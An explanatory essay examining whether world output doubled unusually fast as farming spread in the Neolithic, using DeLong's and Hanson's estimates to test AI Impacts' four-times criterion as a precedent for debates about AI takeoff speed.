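# Did the spread of farming double the world economy unusually fast? The Neolithic as a precedent for rapid growth transitions

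## The question and the background it needs

The Neolithic is the period when people in a region switched from hunting and gathering to farming and herding. It began at different times in different places, first in southwest Asia, where people started to cultivate crops between about 10,000 and 9,000 BC. Estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, suggest that output doubled between about 10,000 and 4,000 BC and again by 3,000 BC. Both doublings were extremely slow by modern standards, but earlier growth seems to have been much slower still.

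In debates about artificial intelligence, some writers expect world output to jump to a much faster rate of doubling without first passing through the rates in between, while others expect a steadier climb. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence on such disputes, examined whether a jump of this kind has happened before in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The spread of farming would be a precedent if it brought such a jump, but if every past acceleration went through intermediate rates, a jump would be something new.

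The prehistoric record is thin, and people disagree about what it shows. Some see two abrupt doublings, some see the start of a separate and faster mode of growth, and some see one stretch of a long, gradual acceleration. Others think the figures are too weak to tell which reading is right.

### From foraging to farming

For nearly all of human existence everyone foraged. The economist Charles Jones stretches a million years of it along an American football field: people hunt and gather for the first 99 yards, and farming appears only in the last one. The image comes from Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

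The change followed the end of the last ice age, whose final cold and dry spell, the Younger Dryas, ended about 11,600 years ago (roughly 9,600 BC). Shortly afterwards, nomadic foragers in southwest Asia settled down, according to *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model*. Archaeologists traditionally link the start of farming there to eight founder crops, including einkorn wheat, emmer wheat and barley.

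These plants took time to become modern crops after people began sowing them. The ears of domesticated cereals hold together until someone threshes them, instead of shattering when ripe and scattering their seed as wild ears do. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, estimate that this trait took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice. Fuller and Stevens (2019), in *Between domestication and civilization*, place the end of cereal domestication at about 7,500–7,000 BC in western Asia and 4,500–4,000 BC in China. Some other crops probably changed faster. One species of squash lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication.

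So the farming revolution took longer than a few generations, at least for cereals. It is less clear what this slow pace implies for the food supply. Larson and colleagues mention large stores of grain in the Near East that was still wild in form, which suggests that people relied on cultivation well before the plants changed.

People also began farming independently in China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, New Guinea, sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America, among other places. Larson and colleagues count at least 11 independent centres, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* allows for up to 19. The counts probably differ partly because it is hard to tell an independent start from one inspired by neighbours. The starts cluster in two periods, about 10,000–7,000 BC and 5,000–2,000 BC. A single crop could take a long time to spread.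 People in Mexico first domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, and *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates its arrival in South America to some 2,500 years later.

By about 4,000 BC, farming had spread thinly over a good part of the world. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019) draws on 711 questionnaires from 255 archaeologists, covering 146 regions on every continent except Antarctica. For that date, the archaeologists reported at least some shifting cultivation in 42% of regions, including regions where it occupied less than 1% of the land. Shifting cultivation was common, meaning practised on 1 to 20% of the land, in just over 14% of regions. Continuous cultivation was common in only 12 regions, around the Mediterranean, in southwest and south Asia, and in eastern China.

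These are expert judgements, and the project's organisers warn that their contacts leaned towards English-speaking archaeologists. They are also shares of regions, not people. Farmers live more densely than foragers, so the farming share of humanity could have been much higher than the share of land.

Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua (2014), in *A sociometabolic reading of the Anthropocene*, estimated the numbers of foragers and farmers with what they call a toy model. They assumed that the number of foragers grew by 0.036% a year from 10,000 BC, subtracted the result from estimates of total world population, and treated the remainder as farmers. By this estimate, farmers came to outnumber foragers only in the last centuries BC. That date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and slower growth among foragers would make it earlier, perhaps much earlier. Still, on both approaches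 4,000 BC looks like an early stage of the spread. The first cities of Mesopotamia arose only after that date, and foragers fell to about 1% of the world's people only around AD 1500, a figure that *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* repeats from earlier work.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Growth compounds because each year's increase adds to the base for the next, so a quantity that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals. At r percent a year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r/100) years, or about 70/r years when r is small.

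At 0.07% growth a year, output doubles in about 1,000 years, because 70 divided by 0.07 is 1,000. Dividing 70 by the doubling time gives the average growth rate, so a doubling in 6,000 years implies about 0.012% a year. Output that stood still for 5,000 years and then doubled in the next 1,000 would show the same average if the only estimates came from the start and end of the period.

All of these rates are tiny. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, as The Korea Times reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. That growth rate is more than 40 times that of an economy that takes a millennium to double. A person who lived for 60 years in the slower economy would see total output rise by about 4%, and one bad harvest could easily hide the change. Calling a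 Neolithic doubling fast therefore means that it was fast compared with earlier doublings.

### Why population stands in for output

Nobody recorded what the world produced in 4,000 BC, so estimates of prehistoric GWP multiply an estimated population by an assumed income per person. Most of the figures that AI Impacts used come from a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note that accompanies the book *What We Owe the Future*, explains that DeLong started from long-run population estimates by another economist, Michael Kremer, and joined them to Angus Maddison's figures for income per person in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For the distant past, the GWP estimates depend mostly on the population estimates.

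The justification for this is a theory about how economies behaved before industry. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, gains in production lead to more people, and income per person returns to near subsistence. Suppose that farmers in a valley learn to irrigate. Harvests per person rise, more children survive, and the population grows. Because the valley's land is limited, each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again, leaving a larger population that is no richer than before.

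*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, gives the standard equations. Leaving out random shocks, they are:

- w = α − βp
- b = c₁ + γw
- d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p is the logarithm of population, and α is the level of technology. In the equation for w, wages fall as population rises, and β measures how steeply. The birth rate b rises with wages and the death rate d falls with them. The parameters γ and δ measure how strongly b and d respond, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Population grows whenever b exceeds d.

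Population growth stops when b equals d, which happens at the wage w* = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ). Technology does not appear in this expression, so however good farming methods become, the long-run wage depends only on how births and deaths respond to the wage. Technology instead affects the size of the population, which settles at p* = (α − w*) / β.

For example, suppose β is one half, its value if labour and land each account for half of farm output. An improvement that would raise wages by 10% with a fixed population will eventually raise the population by about 21%, and wages will return to where they started. Output will also be about 21% higher. In this economy, population and output grow in proportion over the long run, so they double together.

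Jones writes that the average standard of living seems to have risen very little over thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew enormously. Consumption per person then rose steeply within two centuries. Researchers therefore use population as a proxy for economic output before about 1800, but not afterwards.

The equations describe where an economy ends up, but getting there can take a long time. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled a farming community that settles new land. At first the settlers have surplus food, and their birth and death rates stay constant. Shortage then arrives quite suddenly, and the Malthusian phase begins. The surplus phase lasts longer with more land or higher yields per hectare. Early farmers spreading into country that only foragers had used may have spent a long time in this phase. If so,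 a series that holds income at subsistence would understate their output. The theory also does not guarantee that farmers had the same income per person as the foragers before them, which is a separate dispute.

### Christiano's definition and the four-times test

In writing on AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI having small effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts objects that people rarely specify what would count as a takeoff having happened, which makes the durations hard to apply.

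In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that could be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore first live through four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, several times today's rate.

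The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost any path to a one-year doubling would meet the definition, because any one-year doubling in a growing economy falls within some four-year period over which output at least doubled.

AI Impacts turned the definition into the four-times test, which can be applied to past growth. A doubling of output in n years passes if output had not already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. Such a doubling is abrupt and, in Christiano's terms, faster than a slow takeoff.

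If an economy's output doubles over 800 years, then over 300, then over 100, the 100-year doubling fails the test. The doubling before it took less than four times as long (400 years), so the economy had already passed through an intermediate speed. If output had instead doubled every 800 years for as far back as anyone can trace and then doubled in 100, the last doubling would pass, because no earlier one took 400 years or less.

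A doubling passes the test if it took less than a quarter as long as every earlier doubling, whatever its absolute speed. A doubling in 1,000 years therefore passes if every earlier one took more than 4,000 years, and a doubling in 20 years fails if any earlier one took 80 years or less. An economy in which each doubling took half as long as the last would never pass, even though its growth would speed up dramatically. The factor of four is a convention that comes from Christiano's example, and a larger factor would let fewer episodes pass. Using a factor of four, AI Impacts found that two periods in the estimated record pass: 4,000 to 3,000 BC and, on sparser data, 10,000 to 4,000 BC.

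## The case that output doubled unusually fast as farming spread

AI Impacts published its analysis in April 2020, with Daniel Kokotajlo as corresponding author. It found two doublings that passed the four-times test. The later one, from 4,000 to 3,000 BC, fits the underlying figures well. The earlier one has much weaker support and may not be a separate event.

### How AI Impacts ran the test

AI Impacts took DeLong's figures from a table on Wikipedia and applied the test at each date in it.

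Estimated world output slightly more than doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, from $0.77 billion to $1.59 billion (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). Over the previous 4,000 years, it had less than doubled, rising from $0.43 billion to $0.77 billion. Growth before 8,000 BC was slower still.

The other case runs from 10,000 to 4,000 BC, when output rose from $0.37 billion to $0.77 billion. A doubling in 6,000 years counts as unusually fast only if no earlier doubling took 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts was less sure of this case because few estimates exist for such early dates. It noted that in the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC, output grew by only a third of the amount needed to double. At that pace a doubling would take about 45,000 years, and longer if growth had been speeding up. AI Impacts therefore thought it unlikely that output had doubled within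 24,000 years at any earlier time.

A medieval episode came close to qualifying. Output doubled in the 300 years after AD 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in AD 1200, so the episode fails. AI Impacts also thought this might be a different kind of case, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. A clearer reason to leave it out is that, in DeLong's figures, the doubling after AD 1300 took about 230 years and the one after 1000 BC took about 430, so the later doubling was less than twice as fast.

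In May 2020 AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind the analysis was temporarily wrong, so the result is worth checking against DeLong's own numbers.

### How DeLong estimated prehistoric output

The research note for *What We Owe the Future* found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, and one of them, the Maddison Project, starts in AD 1, too late to cover the early spread of farming.

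DeLong took the population figures in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer had collected them to test a theory that larger populations invent more and so grow faster. DeLong's table also includes a figure of 4.5 million for 8,000 BC, a date missing from Kremer's.

There were no data on prehistoric income, so DeLong inferred it from population growth. He compared Maddison's estimates of world income per person since 1820 with the growth rate of world population and found that the two rose together until about the Second World War. In the line he fitted, one extra percentage point of annual population growth goes with $1,165 more income per person. The fit is close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84.

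DeLong read this relationship in a Malthusian way: the more people produce above subsistence, the faster their numbers grow. If the same was true in prehistory, population growth reveals income. His figures approximately follow

y = 340 + 1,165n

where y is annual income per person in dollars and n is population growth in percent a year. The $340 is his figure for a population that hardly grows. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, Kremer's population grew by about 0.07% a year. The formula then gives about $420, which is what DeLong has for 3,000 BC.

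DeLong's preferred series is lower because it adjusts for new goods. Standard income figures value past production at recent prices and don't account for most of today's goods not existing in 1800. To correct for this, he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Because he held 1990 incomes fixed, this lowers prehistoric incomes to around $100 a year. It lowers all of them by nearly the same proportion, so prehistoric doubling times barely change.

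DeLong also reported an alternative that holds income per person constant at $115 before 1500. The table shows both versions.

| Year (BC) | Population (millions) | Income per person, preferred ($) | Output, preferred ($ billion) | Output at constant income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3.34 | 92 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 93 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 4.5 | 96 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
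| 5,000 | 5 | 103 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4,000 | 7 | 109 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 14 | 113 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 2,000 | 27 | 112 | 3.02 | 3.09 |

### Rerunning the test

A doubling rarely starts and ends on dates in the table, so the test requires estimates of output between those dates. The simplest method is to assume that output grew at a constant percentage rate from each date to the next, which gives straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

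In the preferred series, output passed $0.385 billion, half its 4,000 BC level, around 9,470 BC. The doubling that ended in 4,000 BC therefore took about 5,500 years, and no earlier doubling was faster. The next doubling took about 960 years, which is 5.7 times as fast, so it counts as unusually fast.

If income is held constant, output grows in proportion to population, which doubled from 7 to 14 million in 1,000 years. The previous doubling, from 3.5 million around 21,000 BC, took about 17,000 years. That was 17 times as long, so the jump passes. The case is stronger without the inferred changes in income.

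It does the opposite for the earlier case, because population grew only from 4 to 7 million between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. If income per person was constant, output rose by 75% and did not double in those 6,000 years. A doubling that starts in 10,000 BC finishes only around 3,800 BC, two centuries into the later burst. Shifting the dates can recover two successive doublings that both pass, but they would share a single acceleration. It seems better to describe this as one larger jump, in which output grew very slowly for many millennia and then doubled in one millennium.

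### Why the income figures add no independent evidence

DeLong's preferred series shows output fully doubling before 4,000 BC only because income per person rises from $93 to $109. He calculated that rise from the population growth rate rather than observing it, so his output figures depend only on population and how fast it was growing. When population growth speeds up, the formula raises income too, so output accelerates more than population does. Any error in the population figures also carries over into income.

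The fitted line may also not apply to prehistory. It describes an industrialising world, and nothing in the fitted data shows that the relationship holds among foragers or at prehistoric incomes. Before the adjustment for new goods, those incomes are about $340 to $420 in DeLong's series, well below the $788 he gives for 1850.

AI Impacts called the income estimates crude in *Historical economic growth trends*, an earlier page on the same data, though it found the series plausible. DeLong was blunter in a 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, writing that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He justified this by arguing that a preindustrial population with plenty of food can roughly double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1345, so food must have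 been scarce.

That is a good argument that most people lived close to subsistence. But it isn't precise enough to show whether income rose by 17% or fell by a similar amount as farming spread, and the earlier case depends on which of these happened. DeLong (2026), in *Theories of Economic History III*, guessed that income fell from $1,600 to $1,200 when people settled down to farm. (These dollars are on a different scale from the 1998 figures.) If average income had fallen by a quarter by 4,000 BC, Kremer's population figures would imply that output rose by only about 30% in the preceding 6,000 years.

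### How much the jump depends on particular figures

The finding is therefore strongest as a claim about one jump, and about population more than income. It still depends on a few numbers.

The population figure for 4,000 BC matters less than it seems to, because the doubling can be measured from 5,000 BC instead. If the population in 4,000 BC was 8 million instead of 7 million, and income stayed as DeLong has it, the doubling that starts then fails on the preferred series, with a ratio of about 3. In the original figures, a doubling that starts in 5,000 BC takes about 1,400 years. Output had already passed half of its 5,000 BC level by 25,000 BC, so the previous doubling took at least 20,000 years. The ratio is at least 14, and it remains well above four with the higher population.

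The ice age figures are more of a problem. Kremer took the population for 25,000 BC from Edward Deevey and that for 10,000 BC from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Comparing levels from two sources can distort growth estimates, so Kremer based his growth rate for the period on Deevey alone. That rate is 0.0031% a year, about two and a half times the rate calculated from the mixed figures.

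With Deevey's rate, the last doubling before 4,000 BC takes about 10,000 years on the constant-income series instead of 17,000, and the later jump still passes the test comfortably. The change matters much more for the earlier case. AI Impacts estimated 45,000 years for a doubling by extending the growth before 10,000 BC backwards in a straight line. The same calculation with Deevey's rate gives about 20,000 years, less than the 24,000 needed to pass. AI Impacts could reply that growth was slower further back, so that a real doubling took longer, but the reassurance is still much weaker than it first appeared.

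Both cases also depend on what happened between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, a gap in which Kremer's table has no estimates. Population rises from 1 million to 3.34 million over that period, which would be a doubling about every 158,000 years if growth were even. But growth may have come in bursts, perhaps as people moved into empty continents. A single doubling in less than 4,000 years during that period would disqualify the jump after 4,000 BC. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) used DeLong's preferred series but replaced the population figures for the time before 10,000 BC with more recent estimates.

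The acceleration at the other end comes from three population figures: 5 million in 5000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. DeLong thought his choice of estimates made little difference because nearly all of them were close together, but he added that this did not make them correct. The one exception he mentioned, an estimate for around 5000 BC, was about eight times as high as the others, which would mean some 40 million people were alive before the supposed jump began.

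### DeLong's later figures

DeLong has revised his own numbers several times since 1998, and the result of the test changes with them.

In his February 2022 lecture notes, *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past*, DeLong (2022) put world population at 2 million in 8,000 BC, 5 million in 6,000 BC and 15 million in 3,000 BC. He wrote that his earliest figures "can barely even be called 'guesses'". He had income per person falling from $1,200 to $900 with farming. On these numbers, output doubles in about 2,200 years from 8,000 BC, while earlier doublings took about 12,000 years. The jump is large enough to count as unusually fast, but it now comes thousands of years earlier, near the start of farming.

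DeLong's table for another set of lecture notes gives many more people at the start of farming: 5 million in 8,000 BC and 10 million in 6,000 BC, though still 15 million in 3,000 BC. The forager population also grows much faster, from half a million in 30,000 BC. On these figures, output was already doubling about every 6,600 years before anyone farmed. The most abrupt ancient doubling starts around 3,000 BC and takes about 1,150 years, but an earlier one had taken only about 4,060 years, so no ancient doubling in this table passes the test.

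| DeLong's figures | Start of the most relevant doubling | Years it took | Fastest earlier doubling (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, preferred series | 4,000 BC | 960 | 5,500 | 5.7 |
| 1998, constant income | 4,000 BC | 1,000 | 17,000 | 17 |
| February 2022 notes | 8,000 BC | 2,200 | 12,000 | 5.5 |
| Other lecture notes | 3,000 BC | 1,150 | 4,060 | 3.5 |

The last two rows leave out the first entry in each set of notes, a population of 5,000 or 10,000 people around 73,000 BC. Those numbers appear to count only the small group from which most people alive today descend, not everyone alive at the time. Including them would make the February 2022 figures fail too, because population would then have doubled in 1,500 years or less.

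The newest figures again suggest a jump. In the 2026 lecture, DeLong guessed that 45 million people were alive in 3,000 BC, three times his earlier number. He thought the true number could be half that, but probably not as low as a quarter. He put the population in 70,000 BC at perhaps 400,000. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) gives 5 million for about 8,000 BC and calls his long-run figures "not just empirically but conceptually shaky".

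Combined with a fall in income of a quarter, these numbers imply that output doubled about every 17,000 years before 8,000 BC and every 1,800 years in the five millennia after. These averages cover periods too long for the four-times test, which requires the speed of the fastest earlier doubling. Much of the disagreement between DeLong's tables comes from different estimates of how quickly the forager population grew before 8,000 BC, the period for which he has the least evidence.

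## The case that farming was a separate and faster mode of growth

The four-times test identifies a single fast doubling, so its result would be the same if growth had then returned to its old pace. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, made the stronger claim that farming brought a faster rate of growth, which lasted for thousands of years until industry brought a still faster one.

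Each of these periods is a growth mode, a long stretch of roughly constant exponential growth tied to one way of making a living. Many writers had divided history into foraging, farming and industry, and economists had often fitted exponential curves to particular periods, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted a sequence of them to the whole record.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson started with DeLong's preferred series but replaced Deevey's three population figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which he regarded as old speculation, with two others. Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around 2 million BC. They also accepted Kenneth Weiss's estimate of about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points.

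His first model simply adds several exponential terms:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + …

Here Y is world output and t is time in years. Each T is the doubling time of one term, and each A is the size of that term when t = 0. Every term is present throughout. The slowest-growing term starts out largest and dominates until faster-growing ones overtake it.

Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He identified the 860-year term with farming, and it became the largest around 4,700 BC. The 58-year term, which was the largest from 1730 to 1903, was harder to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum to reproduce.

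### Letting the modes interact

He therefore replaced the sum with a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which they normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's output, y is the new mode's, and the power a controls how the two combine. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, the total is the larger of the two, so growth switches at once when the new mode overtakes the old. As a falls towards zero, the switch becomes slower.

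The formula for the growth rate makes this easier to see. If x grows at rate gₓ and y at rate g_y, the total grows at

g = (1 − s)·gₓ + s·g_y, where s = yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

The total's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, where s is the weight on the new mode. The weight is one half when the modes are equal in size, whatever the value of a. When the new mode is half the size of the old one, its weight is 33% in a plain sum (a = 1) and 16% if a is 2.4. When it is twice the size of the old one, the weights are 67% and 84%. A higher value of a therefore shortens the period, around the time when the modes are equal in size, over which most of the change in growth happens.

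To combine three modes, Hanson nested the formula, joining hunting to farming with one power and joining the result to industry with another. The May 2000 revision of his paper gives these estimates, with doublings converted here into multiples:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Began to dominate | Speed relative to previous mode | Growth in world output due to the mode | Power at its transition |
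|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC | – | about 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 580-fold | 0.094 |

Hanson kept the three modes in the abstract of the December 2000 revision but rounded the figures. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred under each mode, and each new mode was about 100 times as fast as the one before it. He also placed an era of animal brain growth before hunting, with a doubling time of 34 million years, though brain size is not a measure of output.

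The farming mode is similar in both models. Its doubling time is 860 years in one and 909 in the other, and the date when it became dominant differs by less than two centuries. The description of industry differs far more between the two models.

### Why farming replaced foraging sharply

A power above 1 means the total is smaller than the sum of its parts. With a power of 2.4, two sectors that would each produce 100 units alone produce about 133 together. Hanson explained this by competition for land and labour. Farmers who clear a wood to plant wheat take that land from the people who hunted there. While farming is small, the loss of foraging output offsets much of its growth, so total output hardly grows. Once farming is much larger than foraging, there is little foraging left to lose, and total output grows at the same rate as farming.

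Industry and the older economy helped each other. Better farming methods freed workers for industry, and farmers adopted industrial technology. In the fitted model, a new mode with industry's power of 0.094 affects growth long before it is large. It already has a weight of 34% when it is a thousandth of the size of the old economy. With farming's power of 2.4, its weight at that size would be less than one ten-millionth.

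The shift to farming was sharp only relative to the foraging economy's slow growth. In the fitted model, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, between roughly 6050 and 3650 BC, while the same change for industry takes only about 430 years. But 2,400 years is about 1% of the foraging economy's doubling time, whereas 430 years is nearly half of farming's. Output therefore had much less chance to double at an intermediate speed during the shift to farming than during the shift to industry.

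The fitted curve therefore passes the four-times test easily. A doubling that starts around 6,100 BC takes about 2,100 years, and the one before it takes about 210,000.

The industrial part of the model is hard to interpret as two real sectors. With a power of 0.094, two equal sectors combine into a total about 1,600 times as large as either. Hanson also noted that if industry comes to dominate only in 2020, much of the non-farming economy must count as part of the old mode. The farming transition is easier to interpret because some people foraged and others farmed, and archaeologists can in principle look for both.

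### A worked example with two sectors

A sharp transition does not require a power above 1. Suppose that foragers produce 99 units of food a year, farmers produce 1, and total output is the sum of the two. Foraging output doubles every 224,000 years and farming output every 900 years. The table shows both sectors over 9,000 years.

| Years from start | Foraging | Farming | Total | Farming's share | Growth of total (% a year) |
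|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 1 | 100.0 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 1,800 | 99.6 | 4 | 103.6 | 4% | 0.003 |
| 3,600 | 100.1 | 16 | 116.1 | 14% | 0.011 |
| 5,400 | 100.7 | 64 | 164.7 | 39% | 0.030 |
| 7,200 | 101.2 | 256 | 357.2 | 72% | 0.055 |
| 9,000 | 101.8 | 1,024 | 1,125.8 | 91% | 0.070 |

Total output takes about 5,970 years to double from 100 to 200, whereas the previous doubling, at the foragers' pace, took some 220,000 years. The next doubling, from 200 to 400, takes about 1,430 years, slightly less than a quarter as long as the one before. Both doublings pass the four-times test. The two after that take about 1,100 and 990 years, and the doubling time then settles close to 900.

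Each sector grows at a constant rate. Total output grows faster over time because the faster-growing sector makes up an ever larger share of it. The total's growth rate passes through every value between the two sectors' rates, but output barely rises while this happens. In the first 3,600 years, the growth rate increases tenfold but output grows by only 16%, which is too little for a complete doubling at an intermediate speed.

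DeLong's series jumps after 4000 BC, thousands of years after people in southwest Asia began to farm. The example produces a similar delay without any special event in the fifth or fourth millennium BC, because farming is too small to affect the total for the first several thousand years. If year zero is 9500 BC, the first doubling ends around 3500 BC.

It also suggests that "two abrupt doublings" and "a new mode of growth" can describe the same event. The two views differ mainly in what they imply about the following millennia. If farming was a new mode, output should have kept doubling about every 900 years.

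### Christiano's partial agreement

Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff is the basis for the four-times test, thinks that growth has mostly accelerated continuously. But he accepted a version of this argument about farming in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on how much historical data can show about past growth.

Christiano divided total food into "food we make" and "food we find". The amount we find fluctuates but may have no real trend. If the amount we make grows steadily, the growth rate could change discontinuously as that amount becomes large relative to what we find. He thought this was the only factor in the history of growth that, before looking at the data, one would expect to cause a discontinuity. For the last 10,000 years, he thought people had too many stories about breaks in growth, none of them very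 compelling.

Christiano's concession was about what could happen in principle. He also expected some blurring, because better technology, such as improved tools, can help people find food as well as produce it. In Hanson's terms, this would push the power below 1 and make the transition more gradual, whereas Hanson's estimate of 2.4 implies a more abrupt one. Competition for land seems likely to have mattered more once farmers were numerous, but the effect Christiano described could have been important earlier, when the same communities often foraged and farmed.

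### What the fit can and cannot establish

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES model. The best hyperbola, a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, had an average error of 10%. This comparison favours separate modes less than it seems to, because the hyperbola is less flexible. A simple hyperbola has three adjustable numbers, while the other two models have eight each. The sum of exponentials has four sizes and four doubling times, and the CES model has three sizes, three doubling times and two powers.

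Christiano made this objection in the same discussion. A model with many more parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong. The extra parameters also carry a penalty before anyone looks at the data, because the more free parameters a model has, the less probable any particular set of values is. He suspected that people take a series of exponentials seriously mainly because they already think of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as distinct events.

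The estimate of the farming transition rests on especially few observations. Only five of the 54 data points date from 5,000 BC or earlier. Only two, at 5,000 and 4,000 BC, fall between 6,050 and 3,650 BC, when most of the rise in the fitted growth rate occurs. With so few points, an estimate of how sharply farming replaced foraging cannot be at all precise, however well the model fits overall.

Growth in the farming era was also far from steady. In DeLong's figures, output roughly doubled in each of the two millennia after 4,000 BC, as a 909-year doubling time would suggest. But the doubling after 1,000 BC took less than half as long, and output in AD 1300 was less than twice its level in AD 100. Hanson attributed the main errors in his first model to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model was not designed to explain. A constant average rate with large swings around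 it could produce this record, but so could other patterns.

Hanson tested his models' forecasts by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition in about 2060. When fitted to the full data, the CES model implies that world output should have been growing by 5 to 6% a year by 2020, but the International Monetary Fund's figure for 2025 was 3.5%. This gap is mostly evidence against the model's estimates for industry, and neither test provides much evidence about farming.

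### How steady was growth before farming?

At first sight, the population figures before 10,000 BC fit a single foraging mode of growth surprisingly well. To grow from 10,000 people in 2 million BC to half a million in 750,000 BC, the population had to double about every 220,000 years. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, it then had to double about every 250,000 years.

But this agreement comes from three population figures, with none between 750,000 and 10,000 BC. Growth could have stopped, reversed or sped up many times in those 740,000 years without affecting the fit. Hawks and colleagues concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period, which is much weaker than finding that it occurred. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, described growth in this phase as likely very slow and "perhaps pretty chaotic".

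Deevey's growth rate for the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC corresponds to a doubling about every 22,000 years, ten times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode. Hanson reasonably left out Deevey's estimates because they were speculative, but this also removed the sign that growth sped up before farming. The straight line that replaced them is partly a result of having so few data points. Going from Deevey's doubling time to farming's 909 years would still be a 25-fold speed-up, so there could have been a jump with farming even if there was no uniform foraging mode before it.

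Hanson has described the transition in different ways. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the switch to farming took a few millennia, which agrees with the sharp transition in his CES model. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he instead predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, and he compared this with the acceleration between 1600 and 1900. The comparison makes sense if you measure each transition against the doubling time of the old mode, since 95,000 years is about 40% of a foraging doubling time and 300 years is about a third of a farming one.

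The two accounts are hard to reconcile, however. In the fitted model, farming's contribution 100,000 years ago is far too small to have any effect. And if growth accelerated over 95,000 years, output could have doubled several times at intermediate rates, and the transition might no longer count as abrupt. Hanson supported the smoother account by citing stone-tipped spears that turned out to be 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that people behaved in modern ways earlier than expected, but they don't show how fast the population was growing.

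### What starts a new mode

Even a perfect fit would not explain why farming began to grow when it did. In both models, the farming term runs back to the first date in the series. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, pointed out that, taken literally, this means the processes that led to farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago, and merely needed different lengths of time to become large enough to notice. Extended backwards, Hanson's farming curve has the odd implication that the farming economy was smaller than the output of one person before about 25,000 BC.

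Roodman added that one can derive a sum of exponentials from a system of linear differential equations, in which each part of the economy changes at a rate that depends on the current size of all the parts. Hanson did not use this derivation, which would have given his model a theoretical basis.

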